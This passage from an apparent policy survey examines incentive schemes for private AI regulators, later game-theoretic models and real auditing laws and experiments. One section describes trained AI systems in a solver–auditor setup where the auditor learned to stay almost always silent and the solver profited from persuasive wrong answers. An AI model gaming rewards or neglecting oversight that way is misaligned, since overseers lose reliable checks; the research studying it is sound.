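Bova and colleagues do not model imperfect monitoring, but they say their scheme requires a government that understands the newest AI systems and can monitor companies independently. They call regulatory markets and government regulation complements rather than substitutes. That is a fair answer, but it removes some of the proposal's appeal, because the shortage of money and talent that led Clark and Hadfield to propose private regulators would also give government a low q. Government's task is easier than a regulator's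 in one respect, since it can study a sample of cases closely. Any improvement in its monitoring lowers the payment it has to make.

### Measuring detection

Government would also need to know how good the regulators are at detection, and Bova and colleagues admit that nobody can say this before the market exists. They suggest estimating the detection rate from the reliability of current audits in related sectors, but worry that the estimate might come too late to change the policy. If the rate is far too low, more money may not raise it. If it is too high, regulators could switch to spot checks, or government could soften the penalties while still requiring companies to fix whatever the regulators find. Bova and colleagues prefer softer penalties because skipping an audit is not always acceptable for AI.

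If regulation succeeds and companies behave well, government will have few incidents by which to judge regulators. Standards may then tighten, and government may start to rate regulators on how well they spot small deviations. Bova and colleagues consider this reasonable only if the methods that find small problems overlap enough with those that would find dangerous ones.

### A market with few companies

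The model has 50 companies and 50 regulators, far more than the handful of developers at the frontier of AI. In the 2024 article, Bova and colleagues reduce each number to about 10. Having fewer regulators makes no difference, but having fewer companies weakens the vigilant incentive, because chance has more influence over which strategy spreads in a small population. Good regulators become rarer in the dilemma zone, where they are needed, and more common where the risk is low. When the main example is run in the six-state chain with 10 companies, they are safe about half the time instead of two-thirds. Slower or noisier learning has a similar effect.

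Population size in the model affects only how strategies spread. Every race has two companies and one regulator, and regulators do not compete for clients. Bova and colleagues expect that with such competition, a market with few regulators would have lower-quality regulators, so the reassuring result for 10 regulators is weak evidence about markets where regulators compete. The model also leaves out collusion between companies, which is easier when there are few of them.

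### Participation and capture

Private firms may not want to be regulators on these terms. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it would be odd to start a business that one missed problem could ruin. They avoid the issue by assuming that a low-quality regulator earns exactly as much as it would outside the market. In practice, government might have to pay extra to attract entrants and to stop large regulators from buying up small ones. The money would come from taxpayers, AI companies or users. Less might be needed if good evaluation turned out to be cheap. Very expensive evaluation could also help, because government might then be able to tell good regulators from bad ones before they did any work.

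The remaining danger is capture, where regulators come to serve the companies they oversee. Regulators may recruit from the same circles as those companies and share their blind spots, or companies may find ways to reward them for approval. Bova and colleagues neither model capture nor claim to solve it, but they argue that a market of many regulators with overlapping responsibilities is harder to capture than a single public body, especially if government is watching too.

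Judging by the paper's numbers, the temptation would be large. In the dilemma-zone example, a company with a safe rival earns 49 if it is safe and 60 if it is unsafe and its regulator looks away. If regulators and companies count their earnings in the same units, the company could offer a regulator with 1.2 at stake up to 11 to look away. To outbid the company, government would have to pay more than 11, even if it found every miss. At that level, regulators would invest everywhere and the market would lose its protection against overregulation. Having many regulators would not help much, since a company needs to win over only the one it has hired.

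## Later models, evidence and real auditing schemes, 2024 to 2026

In the 2024 article, Bova and colleagues concede that their model leaves out what drives competition between private regulators and how to keep that competition in line with democratic values. This is a large gap, because Hadfield and Clark count on companies choosing between regulators to make oversight cheaper and better.

The payoffs from the main example illustrate what could go wrong if each company hired its own regulator instead of sharing one with its rival. If both hire high-quality regulators and develop safely, each earns 49. A company that switches to a low-quality regulator and skips safety earns 60. A company whose rival has switched earns 30 by doing the same and −1 by staying safe. Both therefore end up with lax regulators and earn 30 each, so the original dilemma returns as a choice of regulator. (This calculation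 is not in the paper.) The first company to switch gains 11, the same amount that made a bribe tempting, but a lax regulator could now charge an open fee instead.

Three later models extend the work, but none includes this choice. The best evidence on it comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors.

### Users who judge the regulators

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds users. Its game has three populations: users decide whether to trust and adopt a system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules. A user gains b_U from a safe system and εb_U from an unsafe one, where ε can be negative. Safety costs a developer c_P, and an enforcing regulator imposes a loss of u on an unsafe developer. Regulators receive funding b_R whenever users adopt AI. Enforcement costs them c_R, plus v for each punishment.

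In the basic version, enforcement only adds costs, so regulators never enforce, however harsh the punishment. Developers then skip safety. Users adopt the unsafe systems if ε is positive and stay away if it is negative.

Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. The first is a bounty for catching unsafe developers. If everyone uses AI, regulators gain from enforcing only when the unsafe share of developers exceeds c_R / (bounty − v). In one set of simulations, this threshold is one-third. Developers comply when more than a third of regulators enforce. The two populations can then cycle permanently, with regulators enforcing more when development is unsafe and less when it is safe.

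A bounty therefore achieves more here than in Bova and colleagues' model, where it left regulators lax almost all the time. This is because these developers choose without knowing which kind of regulator they face, so they respond to how common enforcement is.

In the second remedy, users know each regulator's record and adopt AI only if the regulator is good. When all users do this and all developers are safe, an enforcing regulator earns b_R − c_R and a lax one earns nothing, so enforcing earns more whenever b_R is greater than c_R, even though there are no unsafe developers to catch. The funding works much like a vigilant payment, except that users rather than government withhold the money. With funding of 4, the remedy succeeds when enforcement costs 0.5 and fails when it costs 5. At the higher cost it can even do harm, because users turn down unsafe systems that would still have benefited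 them.

This solution assumes that users can tell which regulators are good, which the government in Bova and colleagues' model cannot do. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that public bodies help by registering models and by having evaluators announce their tests in advance. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had the language models GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the game. The models trusted and cooperated less than the theory predicts, and the effect of conditional trust depended on which model was playing.

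### Where a detection rate comes from

The original model assumes a detection rate of 0.6. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) examines how such a rate might arise, using a statistical model of testing rather than a game. The model places the dangers of AI systems on a single scale and gives the tests a sensitivity at each level. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test reveals, so it can be too low but never too high.

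If the sensitivity is a constant k, the chance of noticing that a system has crossed a danger threshold is

1 − e^(−kd),

where d is how far past the threshold the system has gone. A detection rate is then partly a matter of how bad things have become. With k = 2, evaluators reach a rate of 0.6 when the system is about 0.5 past the threshold. With k = 0.5, they reach it only at about 1.8. (These two figures follow from the formula but are not in the paper.)

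The paper's illustrations use a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. With the weaker set of tests, evaluators have just under a 10 per cent chance of missing the crossing altogether. That chance rises to 40 per cent if nobody has built good tests for dangers above 6. If the threshold lies beyond the well-tested range, evaluators miss the crossing more than 80 per cent of the time, even with the stronger set.

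They expect competition between AI companies to produce this kind of gap. Companies under pressure to release first allow little time for testing and put less money into new tests. Early tests keep working for a while, so the estimates look accurate until the systems outgrow the tests. A private regulator could therefore be high-quality when government licenses it and low-quality two years later without having changed anything. This supports vigilant payments that continue over time, but misses also become harder for government to find, since its own tests may have the same gap.

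The paper recommends splitting the budget between tests near the current level of danger and tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators who fund only the first kind fall further behind as AI improves, while those who fund only the second miss the trend towards the threshold. The authors could not estimate sensitivity from real evaluations, because published results from the evaluators METR and Apollo Research report how often models complete tasks or scheme, and those figures are hard to convert into the chance that a danger goes unnoticed.

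### An AI auditor that stopped auditing

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the economics of law enforcement to a pair of AI systems. They cite Bova and colleagues for the finding that incentives for vigilance decline. A "solver" answers a question, and an "auditor" decides whether to have the answer checked. The solver receives r_A if its answer is good or goes unchecked, and r_M if the auditor catches a bad answer. It gains a further Ω from a bad answer, because ordinary training can reward answers that are merely persuasive. The auditor receives r_catch for a catch, and loses r_fp for a false alarm and r_audit for every check.

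Suppose Ω is positive but smaller than r_A − r_M, and a catch is worth more than a check costs. Then no combination of fixed choices is stable. If the solver is always honest, the auditor saves money by not checking. The solver then has a reason to cheat, which makes checking worthwhile again, which makes honesty worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is one in which both choose at random:

- the solver is honest with probability (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp);
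- the auditor checks with probability Ω/(r_A − r_M).

To illustrate with numbers that are not from the paper, let r_A − r_M be 2, Ω 0.5, r_catch and r_fp 1 each, and r_audit 0.1. The solver is then honest 45 per cent of the time and the auditor checks 25 per cent of the time. Doubling the penalty for bad answers halves how often the auditor checks but leaves the solver honest 45 per cent of the time. Tripling the reward for a catch raises honesty to about 73 per cent. This is the inspection game that Rauhut describes.

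Agarwal and colleagues then trained two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, as a solver, which wrote Python programs or declined to, and an auditor, which either wrote a test meant to expose a bug or stayed silent. Under one fixed set of rewards, the solver improved, but partway through training the auditor was staying silent 99.7 per cent of the time.

The reward table helps explain why. The auditor gained 1 for exposing a bug and lost 1 for a false alarm. It lost 0.15 if it wrote a test that failed to find a bug, but nothing if it stayed silent about a faulty program. Once most programs worked, staying silent was therefore the safe choice. These rewards resemble a bounty, and they failed in much the way Bova and colleagues predicted.

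A second fixed scheme happens to look more like a vigilant incentive. It rewarded the auditor with 1 for exposing a bug and also 1 for a test that a correct program passed, with nothing for missing a bug or staying silent. That auditor stayed active, but an active auditor is of little use if those it catches face no consequences. The solver lost no reward when it was caught, and about 61 per cent of its samples were still wrong programs at the end.

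A controller that kept switching between eight sets of rewards produced the best results. Wrong programs fell from 62 to 29 per cent of samples, partly because the solver learned to decline tasks it would probably fail. Each method had only one main training run, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose, but did not test, a scheme in which a judge would review every answer that the auditor flags and a hidden random sample of those it lets through. The scheme would penalize the auditor for any miss that this review exposed. It comes closest of all the later proposals to a vigilant incentive, and it includes the search for misses that the government has to carry out in Bova and colleagues' model.

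### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most direct evidence on how to pay auditors predates all of these models. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to have their pollution audited every year by a private firm that they chose and paid themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

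About half the plants stayed in the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a set fee from a central fund. Independent staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements (back-checks). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, but back-checks showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

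The back-checks and the accuracy pay resemble a vigilant incentive. Auditors lost nothing by honestly reporting that a plant was clean, but they risked lower pay if they concealed a violation. Random assignment and central payment instead address the conflict of interest that arises when a company hires its own auditor. Bova and colleagues' model has no such conflict because its companies do not choose their auditors.

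Because the researchers changed all of these together, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of pay. It does suggest that the choice of regulator, which the model leaves out, matters a great deal. The auditors' main failing was dishonesty, whereas the low-quality regulators in the model lack the tools to detect anything. Staff can check a chimney reading by measuring again, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check an assessment of whether an AI system is dangerous.

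### Who chooses, who pays and what a miss costs

Recent American proposals call private regulators "independent verification organizations". The policy writer Dean Ball argued for a version he calls private governance, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys the laws that followed.

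Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developer, but the law names no body to approve them, so developers apparently have to find their own. Connecticut is starting a voluntary pilot with up to five approved verifiers, whose findings can help a company defend itself in court. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require assessments every six months by verifiers that the Department of Commerce licenses.

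Sources disagree on whether California's SB 813 became law. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a bill that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits, and reports that it failed. Kalkar and colleagues, whose account is probably more up to date, list SB 813 as enacted in September 2026, in a form that lets the state designate verifiers but does not require developers to use them.

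Companies have also made voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what their employees have. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

Kalkar and colleagues want to stop companies from choosing and directly paying their verifiers. A designation body would decide which verifiers qualify. A separately governed fund administrator would collect compulsory, sliding-scale fees from companies, assign the verifiers and pay them. The proposal is partly modelled on the US board that oversees company auditors, which is funded by compulsory fees from the companies whose accounts those auditors check.

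The designation body would re-examine a sample of evaluations, some chosen at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had complained. A verifier whose conclusions were unsupported would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. A verifier that failed seriously or repeatedly would receive no new assignments and could lose its designation.

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What a miss costs the auditor |
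|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Lower pay, in the second year |
| Illinois SB 315 | Apparently the developer | Apparently the developer | No penalty reported |
| Commitments of the six companies | The company | The company | No penalty reported |
| Pooled fund (Kalkar and colleagues) | The fund administrator | Companies, through compulsory fees | Repeat work, lost assignments or loss of designation |

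None of the AI schemes uses a vigilant incentive as Bova and colleagues define it. The pooled fund comes closest. Losing future assignments works like losing a payment, but only if the assignments are profitable. If the fee only covers the cost of good work, a verifier that skimps keeps the savings and gives up little if it loses the next contract.

A federal proposal, the discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act released in June 2026, would instead protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so a verifier could not be sued for mere carelessness. The public backstop that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends deals with unsafe companies but does not by itself penalise careless auditors.

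### Insurance instead of hired referees

AI Frontiers objects that under most of these laws and bills, developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues make the same complaint about the present market and compare it with credit ratings before 2008, when a bank could take its securities to another agency if the first refused them a top rating.

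AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments. Companies could still shop around, but an insurer that covered a dangerous client at a low premium would have to pay for any damage. Insurance somewhat resembles a vigilant incentive in Bova and colleagues' model, because the insurer keeps the premium when nothing goes wrong and loses money when it misses a danger that causes damage. Government also has less searching to do, because injured people have their own reasons to come forward.

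An insurer pays only if harm occurs, so it has less reason to inspect a client when disaster is less likely. Suppose careful inspection costs the insurer 1 and would prevent the client from being unsafe. If the risk of disaster is 0.6, as in the main example, inspection is worthwhile when the payout would be more than about 1.67. If the risk is one in a thousand, the payout has to exceed 1,000. Neither the essay nor the paper makes this calculation. The rare and enormous disasters that worry many AI researchers might also cause far more damage than any insurer could pay for, and any harm beyond what the insurer can pay gives it no further reason to be careful.

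Hadfield and Clark, who favour licensed verifiers, offer one answer to the conflict of interest: a lenient regulator would lose its licence. This works only if government can tell lenient regulators from strict ones, which it cannot do in Bova and colleagues' model.

Kalkar and colleagues propose keeping the verifiers but having the fund administrator, rather than the companies, hire them. The Gujarat results support this, since random assignment and central payment were part of the package that worked. The drawback is that companies that cannot choose their verifier cannot reward a better or cheaper one. The competition that Clark and Hadfield hoped would improve oversight would then have to come from the administrator's decisions about whom to hire.
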